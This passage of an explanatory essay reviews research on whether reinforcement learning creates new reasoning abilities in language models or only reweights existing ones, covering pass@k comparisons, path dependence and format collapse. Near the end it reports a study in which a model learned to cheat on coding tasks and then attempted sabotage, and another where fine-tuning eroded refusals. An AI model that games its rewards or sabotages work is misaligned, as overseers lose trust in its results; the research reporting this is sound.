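If reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing solutions more frequent, it doesn't have to cross a valley to find them. Researchers test this by giving the base model and the trained model the same problems and comparing their pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, as k grows from one to hundreds or thousands. The trained model usually leads at k = 1. If the base model catches up at large k, it could already solve the same problems, though less reliably.

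### What a crossing of the curves means

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 20% of attempts and the second in 1%. The trained model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 10.5%. With 11 or more attempts per problem, the base model is ahead, and with 100 it averages 82% to the trained model's 50%.

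For any single problem, 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> rises with p, so the model with the higher success rate leads at every k. The average curves can therefore cross only if training lowered the success rate on some problems. A crossing doesn't rule out gains, because a model can learn to solve ten new problems while losing the ability to solve twenty old ones.

### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by GRPO on maths problems. On all six maths benchmarks, the trained models scored higher at small k, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained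 version at k = 128. Results were similar for programming and for questions about images. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

Changes to the training recipe made little difference. Six algorithms gave similar curves, and using 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 improved pass@k only slightly. The trained model's output was less random than the base model's, but raising its sampling temperature to compensate didn't close the gap. By contrast, a model that had learned from a stronger model's written solutions beat its base model at every k, so the test can detect new abilities.

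Yue and colleagues also calculated how probable the trained model's responses to two competition problems were under the base model. Per token, these responses were about as probable as the base model's own more likely responses. This suggests that the base model could have written them, although two problems are a small sample.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks only at problems that training appeared to fix. These were 29 grade-school maths problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training when always choosing its most probable token, but got right afterwards. Given 64 random samples per problem, the original model solved all 29. But it was already close to solving them, since a single sample was correct 23.5% of the time.

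Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, counted individual problems instead of comparing averages. They gave each model between 256 and 8,192 attempts per problem and recorded which problems it solved at least once:

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
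| OLMo 2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Some of these changes are due to chance. If a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average, 256 attempts will all fail 37% of the time, so two batches from the same model would show both gains and losses. But chance alone wouldn't make losses exceed gains for every model. Losses can also grow during training. In a run with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the number of olympiad problems lost rose from 22 at step 30 to 61 at step 300, while the number gained fell from 13 to 5.

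### Lucky guesses

A large k makes it easier to solve a problem by guessing. Many of these tests use AIME, an American high-school math competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Uniform random guessing would solve an AIME problem 1.6% of the time with 16 attempts and 64% of the time with 1,024.

Guessing helps the base model more than the trained model, because the base model's answers are more varied. A model that keeps giving the same wrong answer has fewer chances to guess the right one. Wu and colleagues measured the entropy of the final answers in 32 attempts per problem. For a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, training reduced it from the equivalent of about five equally common answers to about two.

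To see how much lucky guesses mattered, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. For grade-school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25, and the trained model to 23 of 25. For AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. Guesses can't explain the crossings in programming either, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. But guesses do make the size of the base model's lead on maths uncertain.

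### The support argument

A model's support is the set of responses it gives a probability above zero. Wu and colleagues prove that training on a model's own samples can't add a correct response to its support, because the model never samples a response with zero probability and so is never rewarded for it. In practice the theorem rules out no responses, because the softmax function gives every token a probability above zero, which puts every possible response in the support from the start.

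They therefore also consider responses whose probability is below a small threshold τ, and derive an upper limit on what one update can give such a response:

$$\gamma+(1-\gamma)\,e^{\beta}\left(\tau+\sqrt{2\delta}\right)$$

Here γ is the share of deliberate exploration, β is the strength of the reward weighting, and δ is the maximum Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the base model. The formula's upper bound is informative only if the policy has hardly moved. Raising the success rate on one problem from 20% to 90% requires a divergence of at least 1.15. At that divergence the bound is above 1, so it rules nothing out, because no probability can exceed 1.

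A different result in the same paper changes how one should read the crossings. If q is the base model and training does nothing except favour correct responses, the trained policy is

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;q(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta R(x,y)}$$

where R is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. This multiplies the odds of success on every problem by e<sup>β</sup>. The success rate can't fall on any problem, so pass@k can't fall at any k. Pure reweighting would therefore never produce a crossing. The losses must come from something else, such as the small number of samples or the parameters that different problems share.

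Pure reweighting could also reach extremely rare solutions. The policy above maximizes expected reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence from the base model. With a common penalty coefficient of 0.001, β is 1,000, and the best policy would succeed almost every time even if the base model succeeded once in 10<sup>100</sup> attempts. A learner stays close to its base model because it has to find a success before it can reinforce it.

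### Longer training and larger samples

Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged training can enable a model to solve problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and reported large gains in pass@k at large k on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. They thought earlier tests had relied too much on maths, on which base models had already been trained so heavily that reinforcement learning stopped exploring early.

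Wu and colleagues tested the ProRL model again with more attempts. The results on a set of dice puzzles show how much the conclusion can depend on k:

| Attempts per puzzle | Base model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 18% |
| 32 | 10% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 48% | 100% |
| 8,192 | 100% | 100% |

A test that stopped at 1,024 attempts would have classed about half of these puzzles as newly solvable. Wu and colleagues count all of them as already solvable by the base model, though the difference between 32 attempts and 8,192 is large for a user. On some other tasks in the collection, ProRL solved puzzles that the base model never solved. But zero successes in 8,192 attempts only show, with 95% confidence, that the base model's success rate is below about one in 2,700.

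Training can use much rarer successes than that. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models from scratch on text games in which a familiar tool, such as a key, usually opens a chest. After two failures, switching to another tool is more likely to work. They controlled how often the pretraining games showed this switch, then applied GRPO. Most runs learned to switch for either all nine tested rules or none.

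A single number, calculated from the base model before training, predicted which of 400 runs would learn. If a run has M groups of G rollouts and each rollout makes a successful switch with probability p, the expected number of groups with at least one such success is

$$M\left[1-(1-p)^G\right]$$

A run had about a 50% chance of learning with 35 such groups, 10% with 10, and 90% with 80. When the switch appeared in at most 1 of 232 relevant decisions in the pretraining games, none of 90 runs learned it, and training made it rarer. But with four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that appeared in 1 of 232 decisions. The first runs had failed because they were too short to cross a plateau, not because of a limit on reinforcement learning.

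If the same threshold applied to a run with 48,000 groups of 16 rollouts, a success rate of one in 22,000 would give the run an even chance. A model with that success rate has a pass@1024 of less than 5%, and would score 0% on a test of 16 such problems almost half the time. The threshold depends on the algorithm, learning rate and model size, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that a base model can score zero on a demanding sampling test and still succeed often enough for training to begin.

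### Learning to combine skills

Sampling whole solutions also misses abilities that training can build in stages. Suppose a solution needs four unusual steps and the base model takes each one with probability one in a thousand. The complete solution then appears about once in a trillion attempts, so any practical number of samples would almost certainly miss it. If training on easier problems rewards each step separately and raises its probability to one half, the complete solution appears in about 6% of attempts.

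In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a language model to combine skills it already has. They first taught a model individual functions that transform strings of text, then rewarded it for predicting the result of applying one function after another. The model learned to predict the results of combinations it hadn't practised, including longer chains. The skill also transferred to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Neither effect appeared when they used the same data for ordinary next-token training. As the number of samples per problem, k, grew, the trained model's lead could shrink on easy problems but widened on hard ones, so averaging across difficulty levels can hide real gains.

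Other experiments suggest that attempts at composition have to succeed sometimes early in training. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on separate maths skills often mastered them, with accuracy above 69%, but almost always failed on problems that needed two of them together. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), which started with chains of four string functions, direct reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy. After supervised training on composed examples had raised accuracy to about 40%, reinforcement learning improved it to about 50% with half as much training. The two-function problems in Yuan's experiment would have provided an easier first step. DELTA and *Primitives and Paths* also found that learning depended on a few initial successes.

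A base model may also lack a whole strategy. In *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026), one version of a small Qwen model learned to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, another by working backwards, and a third by both methods. All three scored about 80% before reinforcement learning. On harder puzzles, the version that knew both methods then reached at least 95% by learning when to use each. The forwards-only version levelled off at about 60% and the backwards-only version at about 50%, and neither discovered the method it lacked.

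### A grammar in which every step is visible

Yuan's experiment started from a large pretrained model, which may have learned to combine functions from its pretraining data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language with 20 letters. Each rule of the language expands a letter into a short string. For example, *a* can become *qs*, *q* can become *nd*, and *s* can become *iq*. A contraction applies a rule in reverse. They pretrained the model on long random chains of expansions and contractions, applied one at a time.

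The model then had to reduce a word to the letter that had produced it. For example, it could reduce *ndiq* to *a* by contracting *nd* to *q*, *iq* to *s* and then *qs* to *a*. It earned a reward of 1 if it used the correct format and ended at the right letter, whether or not the steps in between followed the rules.

Responses had a limit of 256 tokens. Problems at level 1 fit within it when solved one contraction at a time, but those at level 2 need one step too many, those at level 3 two, and those at levels 4 and 5 even more. Reinforcement learning used only levels 1 to 3. The researchers first tested the pretrained model on 16 problems per level:

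| Attempts | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50.0% | 6.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 256 | 50.0% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 62.5% | 18.8% | 6.3% | 0% | 0% |

After GRPO, the model solved problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts by inventing shortcuts. One kind, a macro contraction, combines several dependent steps into one. For example, if *ae* contracts to *c* and *bc* to *a*, the model can turn *bae* directly into *a*. Another kind, a parallel contraction, shortens two separate parts of the word in the same step.

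At first, training mainly improved single contractions, and the shortcuts came later. Macro contractions began to rise at around iteration 5,000 and overtook single contractions at around iteration 12,500, while parallel contractions appeared later. By the end, the model had already used most of its macro contractions at earlier checkpoints, so it had built up a stable set of methods.

This result doesn't fit the view that training only selects complete solutions the base model already produces. But the new ability was narrow. The pretrained model already knew every individual contraction, and much of its failure on harder problems came from hitting the length limit. Sixteen problems per level are also too few to show that its success rate on levels 4 and 5 was zero. The clearest evidence that training constructed solutions is that single steps improved before combinations of them did.

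Pretraining determined whether a model could develop shortcuts. Models whose pretraining chains contained many contractions in a row developed more shortcuts, and developed them earlier. Abdulsalam and colleagues also pretrained a model on the same total number of contractions but with fewer in a row, and it developed few shortcuts. The model needed to have seen long runs of contractions as well as learned the individual rules.

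### Why imitation levels off

The same researchers compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which samples solutions from the model, keeps the successful ones and trains the model to imitate them. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first, then levelled off while GRPO kept improving. The gap was largest on the hardest problems. The model trained with rejection fine-tuning also tried many shortcuts, but most of them broke the rules.

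GRPO can filter out such shortcuts because it learns from failures as well. Suppose n of the G rollouts in a group succeed, and a particular shortcut appears in k<sup>+</sup> of the successes and k<sup>−</sup> of the failures. Adding up the advantages of all rollouts that contain it gives

$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}\right)$$

The total is positive only if the shortcut is more common among successes than among failures. In a group of four with two successes, an invalid shortcut that appears in one success and both failures has a total of −1, so GRPO makes it rarer. Rejection fine-tuning discards both failures and trains the model to reproduce the full successful solution that contains the shortcut.

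With unlimited samples and very small updates, imitation would push in the same direction as the policy gradient. A useless habit would be as common in the successful solutions as in the model's output overall, so copying them wouldn't make it more frequent. But with only four rollouts per problem, imitation repeatedly copies whatever habits happen to accompany the successes. GRPO also gives a lone success in a group of four three times the weight it gives each success when three of the four succeed, which may help on hard problems. The comparison doesn't separate this effect from the effect of contrasting successes with failures.

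### Boolean circuits and a trillion parameters

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3 4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying logic circuits. They wrote the gates in unfamiliar symbols and taught the model to eliminate one gate at a time. At four of the five difficulty levels, solving a problem this way took more than the 128 tokens allowed. Before GRPO, the model rarely solved these problems within 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of these levels within 16 attempts, always using at least one valid shortcut.

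The shortcuts worked with new variable names, so the model hadn't simply memorised strings. It also correctly replaced "X or (Y xor Y)" with X in 7 of 9 cases. Training had never required this shortcut, but it is closely related to the ones the model had practised, since "Y xor Y" is always false. The model succeeded in 0 of 11 cases on a structurally different simplification, from "(X and Y) or X" to X.

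In the trillion-parameter Ring-Zero run, Tang and colleagues found signs of both expansion and reweighting. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They call the first phase discovery and the second sharpening. The early rise contrasts with the steady fall in pass@256 that Yue and colleagues saw, but it doesn't prove that the model invented new methods. Tang and colleagues think training unlocked abilities that were dormant after pretraining. They also raised the response limit in stages from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, which left more room for long solutions.

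They describe the knowledge from pretraining as a "rigid upper bound" that reinforcement learning can't exceed. The fact that pass@1024 levels off is weak evidence for this, because it can also stop rising when a test has few unsolved problems left. Wu and colleagues found that a model with only 7 billion parameters solved every AIME 2025 problem in 8,192 attempts, before the reinforcement learning they were studying.

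### Valleys that sampling can't detect

A high pass@k doesn't rule out a valley, although a very low one is a sign of a plateau. In the earlier example of two independent habits, the model that initially checks 20% of its solutions and revises 20% does both in 4%. Training removes both habits, even though a sample of 100 solutions from that initial model would contain at least one with both 98% of the time.

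The vision model that stopped zooming is a real example, since it lost a skill it had used often at the start. If some problems could be solved only by zooming, the model's curves from before and after training might cross. But ordinary forgetting and a loss of diversity can also make the curves cross, and the curves don't show whether more practice with zooming would have led to a higher reward.

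The test can't compare the models on a better behaviour that neither has reached. The shortcuts in the grammar are also weak evidence about valleys, because a correct shortcut never lowers the reward and sometimes makes a problem solvable for the first time. Testing for a valley requires changing the training. Researchers can keep a skill in use while it still lowers the reward, as Su and colleagues did with their bonus for zooming, and then see whether the model keeps using it once the bonus no longer applies.

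## Experiments on how the starting point decides the outcome

A valley matters only if it changes where training ends up. Researchers can test this by changing the starting model while keeping the reward, the algorithm and the training problems the same. If the final behaviours differ, the reward didn't determine them by itself.

### A test for path dependence

Path dependence is weak if different starts lead to the same behaviour at different speeds, and strong if they lead to different behaviours. The two are easy to confuse because every run stops after a limited number of steps. In the two-action problem with the exact gradient, a learner with an initial success rate of 0.01% takes nearly a hundred times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 1%. An experimenter who stopped both runs soon after the faster learner reached 50% would see two very different policies, although both learners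 were converging to the same one.

Two runs from the same model also differ by chance, because they sample different rollouts. A fair test therefore repeats training from each start with several random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. Let W be the typical difference between final models that share a start, and B the typical difference between final models that don't. If B is much larger than W, the start matters. If B has shrunk to about the size of W and stays there with further training, the runs have converged.

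Hu and colleagues trained three vision models on different examples of tool use. The models converged to similar accuracy, but one used tools in most of its answers and another hardly ever did.

Strong path dependence can occur without a valley. A plateau can keep two runs apart, and so can a reward that is the same for both runs' behaviours, because switching from one behaviour to the other then wouldn't increase the reward.

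### Changing the odds of success before training

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, set the starting probability of a single behaviour directly. They chose a famous film quote and fine-tuned one copy of each model to produce it more often and another to produce it as rarely as possible. They then rewarded both copies and the original model for producing the exact quote. The table shows how often each one did so before and after reinforcement learning:

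| Model | Probability raised | Original | Probability lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.5% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.3% → 0.7% | 0% → 0% |

The raised and original versions of Qwen2 7B converged after the original spent about 40 steps on a plateau, so the starting point only weakly affected this model's outcome. The other three models ended in very different places depending on where they started, but the obstacle was again a plateau, since producing the quote never lowered the reward. The original Qwen3 1.7B had improved about twentyfold by the end, and a longer run might have closed the gap.

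Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment with one competition maths problem and a 7-billion-parameter model. The raised, original and lowered versions started with success rates of 26.6%, 3.9% and 0%. When rewarded only for the right answer, they ended at 85.9%, 10.2% and 0%. With partial credit for each of five steps in the solution, they ended at 86.7%, 92.2% and 0%. Each figure comes from 128 attempts, so the difference between 86.7% and 92.2% could be due to chance.

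Partial credit made two of the three starts converge, so the effect of the starting point depends on the reward as well as the model. Even the lowered version earned increasing partial credit, reaching an average reward of about 0.6, but it never reached the answer. The partial credit was unusually good because the researchers designed it for a single problem whose solution they knew.

### Methods and habits that a model starts with

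The arithmetic experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues changed the methods available at the start rather than one probability. Its three models, which could work forwards, backwards or both ways, had scored about equally well before reinforcement learning, but only on easier puzzles. On the hard ones they were already different. Half of these puzzles asked for the result of a series of operations and half for the unknown number at the beginning:

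| Methods known at the start | Find the result | Find the starting number | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% | 57.0% → 58.3% |
| Backwards only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% | 24.5% → 50.8% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% | 47.0% → 95.7% |

The forwards-only model started ahead but finished far behind. This happened with all three fine-tuning seeds, each followed by one reinforcement learning run.

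The single-method models solved about 11% of their weak type of puzzle, but most of these successes were probably lucky guesses, since the puzzles have only 11 possible answers and uniform guessing succeeds 9% of the time. A success rate of 11% is usually high enough to learn from, because most groups of eight rollouts contain a success, but rewarding lucky guesses doesn't teach a better method.

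Even the model with both methods reached a final reward of only 51–54% in three of four settings when the learning rate was five times higher, compared with 96–98% at the normal rate. That is about the level of a model with one method, but this test recorded only rewards, so it doesn't show whether the model had lost one of its methods.

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compares two models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, that both started with low scores on Countdown. After 250 steps of PPO with the same settings, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Even before training, Qwen often checked its results and abandoned approaches that weren't working, while Llama rarely did either.

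To test whether these habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on examples written by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Examples with backtracking, which means giving up a failed approach and trying another, let Llama match or exceed Qwen after the same reinforcement learning. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text left it at 30–35%, so longer responses were not enough. Examples with only wrong solutions worked as well as correct ones, as long as they showed the habits. Llama therefore needed to learn a way of searching that would sometimes lead to right answers, and it could do so without seeing any.

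Which habits survived training also depended on the starting point. When the examples combined backtracking with checking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target, training strengthened backtracking and checking but made the other two habits rarer. When the examples combined backtracking with only setting subgoals or only working backwards, that second habit persisted. The reward was the same each time, so whether a habit survived depended on which other habits the model had.

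The gap between the original Qwen and Llama is less certain to be permanent, because the two models may have stopped at different points on the same path. When Qiu and colleagues searched for good settings for each model on Countdown, Llama 3.2 3B did slightly better with policy gradients than Qwen2.5 3B. The model versions and the task may have differed between the two experiments, but the result is a reason not to treat a twofold gap under one set of settings as a fixed property of the two model families.

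### When one format takes over

Nobody outside the companies that made Qwen and Llama knows exactly what data the models were pretrained on. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Echo Chamber* by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on public data. The data included three collections of maths solutions, two written as code in different styles and one in ordinary language. Each collection had a recognisable format, so the researchers could see which one a model's answers resembled.

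After pretraining, the models used a mixture of formats. PPO on grade-school maths problems then moved them towards a single format, usually within the first pass through the problems, and accuracy rose most during this switch. The models usually settled on the format that had been most accurate at the start, but a comparison of two small models shows an exception.

The first of these models initially wrote 62% of its solutions in the style of a collection called OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% in the style of another, TinyGSM. It then switched almost entirely to TinyGSM. The second model had seen twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, yet it started with a similar mixture. In both models, the TinyGSM solutions were initially more accurate, but the second switched to OpenMathInstruct1 and ended with lower accuracy than the first. Neither the initial shares nor the initial accuracies explain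 why the two models went in opposite directions. Ruling out chance would require several runs from each model.

In the 1-billion-parameter model, ordinary language became the dominant format, although it was the rarest at the start and less accurate than TinyGSM. This model ended up more accurate than the small one trained on the same data. Training can therefore move a model towards a method that looks worse at first, which counts against the idea that an initial disadvantage always traps a learner. However, the formats' accuracies may be misleading, because the gradient depends on how the formats compare on the same question, and a model might use one format mainly for easy questions and another for hard ones.

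With a stronger penalty for moving away from the base model, the small model still wrote some solutions in ordinary language, and its final accuracy was about the same. So two policies with different mixtures of formats can earn nearly the same reward.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) explains why this is common with a reward of 1 or 0. A policy that always gives the same correct answer and a policy that spreads its probability over every correct answer both earn 1, so the reward doesn't favor either one. In theory, adding a small penalty for distance from the base model breaks the tie. If the penalty is β times the KL divergence, the best policy approaches the base model with its wrong answers removed as β approaches zero, which keeps the variety of the base model's correct answers.

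Dymetman trained a policy to produce three-digit responses, with each digit 0, 1 or 2. A response was correct if its first and last digits matched, so nine of the 27 possible responses were correct. The policy chose the last digit by looking only at the middle one, so it couldn't represent the ideal policy exactly. Training started from the base model and followed the exact gradient. With β at 0.2, the policy gave 97% of its probability to 000, 111 and 222 combined. With β at 0.1, it gave 97% to 000 alone. A similar collapse happened for all eight randomly generated base models.

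A short calculation shows that a policy that divides its probability among the three repeated-digit responses scores higher on the objective than one that always answers 000. The two are equally correct, but the first is closer to the base model, where the three responses make up about half of the correct output and 000 alone about a third. For a policy that has settled on 000, however, starting with a 1 is a mistake unless it also ends with a 1, and vice versa, so each change hurts without the other, like the two mutations in the fitness valley.

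Dymetman also tried a policy that had access to both earlier digits and so could represent the ideal policy. It still collapsed when β was very small. Starting from the solution for a moderate β, instead of from the base model, substantially reduced the collapse, even though the objective was the same. Dymetman gives no figures for this warm start, but it directly shows strong path dependence. The gradients were exact, so sampling noise can't be the cause.

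### Models that pass the same tests

In most of these experiments, a careful test before reinforcement learning could have revealed the relevant difference between the starting points. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, looked for differences that such tests miss. They took a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had been trained on 49 billion tokens and made six copies. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens, about 1% more, from a different source: web text, web text with a different filter, writing about norms and values, safety text, maths or synthetic educational text. The safety text contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those answers.

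All branches then received the same fine-tuning, which taught them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Afterwards, their scores for refusal, instruction following and general ability were within about one percentage point of each other. Lu and colleagues then trained each branch further in the same way and measured how much of its refusal behavior it lost.

With direct preference optimization (DPO), the web branch lost 32.2 points of refusal on average and the safety branch lost 24.0. The two branches also went through GRPO with a reward for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. They learned this about equally well, reaching 59.4% and 58.7% accuracy, but the web branch lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety branch only 6.1. A second arithmetic task gave a similar result.

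The other four branches gained little or no protection, or gained it on only some of the tests. The order of the training texts also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on both the safety text and the alternative web text, in opposite orders. After preference training, the branch trained on the safety text last had lost an average of 21 points across three sets of harmful requests, and the branch trained on it first had lost 36.

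This is strong path dependence, but it isn't evidence of a valley, because the arithmetic reward didn't depend on whether the model refused harmful requests. Training changed refusal as a side effect, by an amount that depended on features of the network that the earlier tests hadn't measured.

The effect also shrank quickly when the last batch of text was a smaller share of pretraining. With preference training, the safety branch's advantage fell from 9.1 points for a model already trained on 49 billion tokens to 3.0 points at 504 billion and about 0.5 at 4 trillion. The 3.0-point advantage varied so much between seeds that it could be zero. When Lu and colleagues instead shortened the last batch for the 49-billion-token model, 50 million tokens still had a clear effect and 5 million had almost none. A frontier model's pretraining is much longer, so its final 500 million tokens would probably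 matter little, though its developers may use far more than that in a final stage.

The protected behaviour was partly undesirable, because the safety branch also refused more harmless requests than the other branch. The two branches' outputs differed at most weakly in harmfulness, as measured by a classifier.

### Rewards that contain no information

Random rewards are an extreme test of the starting model's influence. According to Clay and colleagues, Rulin Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that random or even wrong rewards could improve the maths scores of Qwen models, but other model families didn't benefit in the same way. Qwen2.5-Math also began reasoning in code more often, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so.

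If the reward is a random number unrelated to the response, every policy has the same expected return, so the return landscape is flat and the policy gradient is zero on average. Any change in the policy during training must come from the starting model, the training prompts, the noise in the samples and details of the algorithm, such as PPO's limit on changes in probability.

Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B and OLMo 3 models with random rewards. Qwen's maths scores rose when it was trained on 100 maths prompts, as in the earlier work. When it was trained on 10,000 prompts from ordinary conversations, it hardly improved on one maths benchmark and got worse on another. An OLMo 3 model trained on 100 maths prompts fell from 86% to about 32% on grade-school maths by step 400, but lost only two or three points on tests of general knowledge and instruction following. With a broad set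 of prompts, its scores collapsed on all three tests.

Their explanation is that random rewards on a narrow set of prompts strengthen whatever the model was already likely to say, which helps only if those answers are correct and otherwise does harm. This can't fully explain the results, because OLMo was right 86% of the time on grade-school maths before training. A common response also gets below-average random rewards as often as above-average ones, so something else must make the training favour common responses.

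These experiments show that a model's score can rise after training even if the reward taught it nothing. Comparisons of starting points should therefore include a run with random rewards, particularly for Qwen models, to measure how much of the improvement occurs without an informative reward.

### Shortcuts and cheating

Training can also amplify unwanted behaviour that the reward barely penalises. In *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to answer factual questions using web search and maths questions using Python. The researchers added an irrelevant tag, such as one that looked like a web index number, to every factual question. Before training, the model searched the web on 0.1% of grade-school maths problems with this tag. After 30 steps of GRPO, it searched on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% of the same problems without the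 tag.

The reverse experiment, which put code-like tags on the maths questions, produced little unnecessary use of Python. During training, accuracy on the factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on the maths questions stayed at 45–50%. Yang and colleagues conclude that a shortcut forms only for a tool the model has learned to use well. The two tools also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of competence.

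The model's associations from pretraining probably mattered too. When the researchers put the code-like tags on the factual questions, the tags raised searching on maths problems by at most 3.5 points. The original model had shown no sign of responding to any of the tags, so this is another tendency that training brought out and a test before training would have missed.

The shortcut also depended on how reliably the tag appeared with questions that needed search. One tag increased searching on hard maths problems by 11.7 points when 80% of tagged questions needed search, but produced no increase when 70% did. With only one run per condition, the exact threshold is uncertain. Penalising each tool call that another model judged unnecessary eliminated the shortcut without lowering accuracy. The original reward landscape was almost flat with respect to needless searches, and the penalty added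 a slope away from them.

Knowledge of how to cheat is a more serious example. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, through additional training documents or its prompt. They then used reinforcement learning to train it in real coding environments where such cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other situations, for example by attempting sabotage. Because the researchers supplied the knowledge, the experiment doesn't show how often a model would discover the cheats unaided.

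### How far repeated runs agree

Runs that start from the same model tend to reach similar scores. *EchoRL* (2026) reports three GRPO runs from Qwen2.5-Math 7B that averaged 44.6% over six maths benchmarks, with a 95% interval of ±0.4 points. That interval uses a formula for large samples. A formula suited to three runs would give about ±0.9 points, which is still narrow. Three DAPO runs averaged 47.7% with a similar spread, so the random seed mattered less than the choice between two closely related algorithms. But similar averages don't show that the three models solved the same problems or used the same methods.

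The refusal experiment shows more clearly what scores can hide. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of accuracy on the rewarded arithmetic task was 0.5 points or less in each branch. For the loss of refusal, which didn't affect the reward, it was about 3 points. By the measure described at the beginning of this section, the two branches had roughly converged on arithmetic, where they differed by 0.7 points, but not on refusal, where they differed by 10.8.

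Chance can also decide the outcome when a useful behaviour is rare. In the text games of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, runs near the threshold had an even chance of learning to switch tools, and few learned it only partly. Two runs from equally good starting points could therefore end at opposite extremes.

Models converged most clearly when every starting model already showed the useful behaviour at a workable rate. Llama caught up with Qwen once it had learned to backtrack, and the original Qwen2 7B caught up with a copy that was initially eight times as likely to produce the quote. When the starting models had learned different things, training often preserved the gap. Zhao and colleagues tested their larger models on competition maths before and after PPO on grade-school problems. Three models trained on a large collection of solutions in ordinary language rose from 33–35% to about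 44%, while two whose training included solutions only in code rose from 5–9% to 10–13%.

None of these comparisons involved a model with more than 8 billion parameters, and few repeated the reinforcement learning enough times to measure how much chance affected the results. To show convincingly that models from different starting points converge, an experiment would need to run several seeds from each of several starting points, train until the reward levels off, and compare the methods the models use as well as their scores.

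To test whether a valley separates two runs, researchers could fine-tune the lower-scoring model on a few of the other model's solutions and then resume the original training. If the resumed training erases the new behavior after a little fine-tuning but leads to the higher score after more, a valley separated the model from that score. If the new behavior becomes more common after even the smallest amount of fine-tuning, the model was on a plateau.

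## How far reinforcement learning resembles natural selection

Like evolution, training depends on its history, so the same reward can lead to different results. How closely the two processes match depends on which part of training corresponds to an organism. If each answer counts as an organism, a policy resembles a large population, because it spreads its probability over many answers at once. But most training runs have a population of one if the organism is the whole network.

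### A policy as a population of answers

Suppose a model is working on one problem, and each complete answer i is a single action with its own logit θ<sub>i</sub>. The softmax function gives this answer a share p<sub>i</sub> of the probability. When the logits change over time, the shares change at the rate

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt}=p_i\left(\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}-\sum_j p_j\frac{d\theta_j}{dt}\right)$$

so an answer gains share if its logit rises faster than the average logit. Now let each logit rise at a rate equal to the answer's reward r<sub>i</sub>, and let r̄ be the average reward, Σ<sub>j</sub> p<sub>j</sub>r<sub>j</sub>. The result is the replicator equation:

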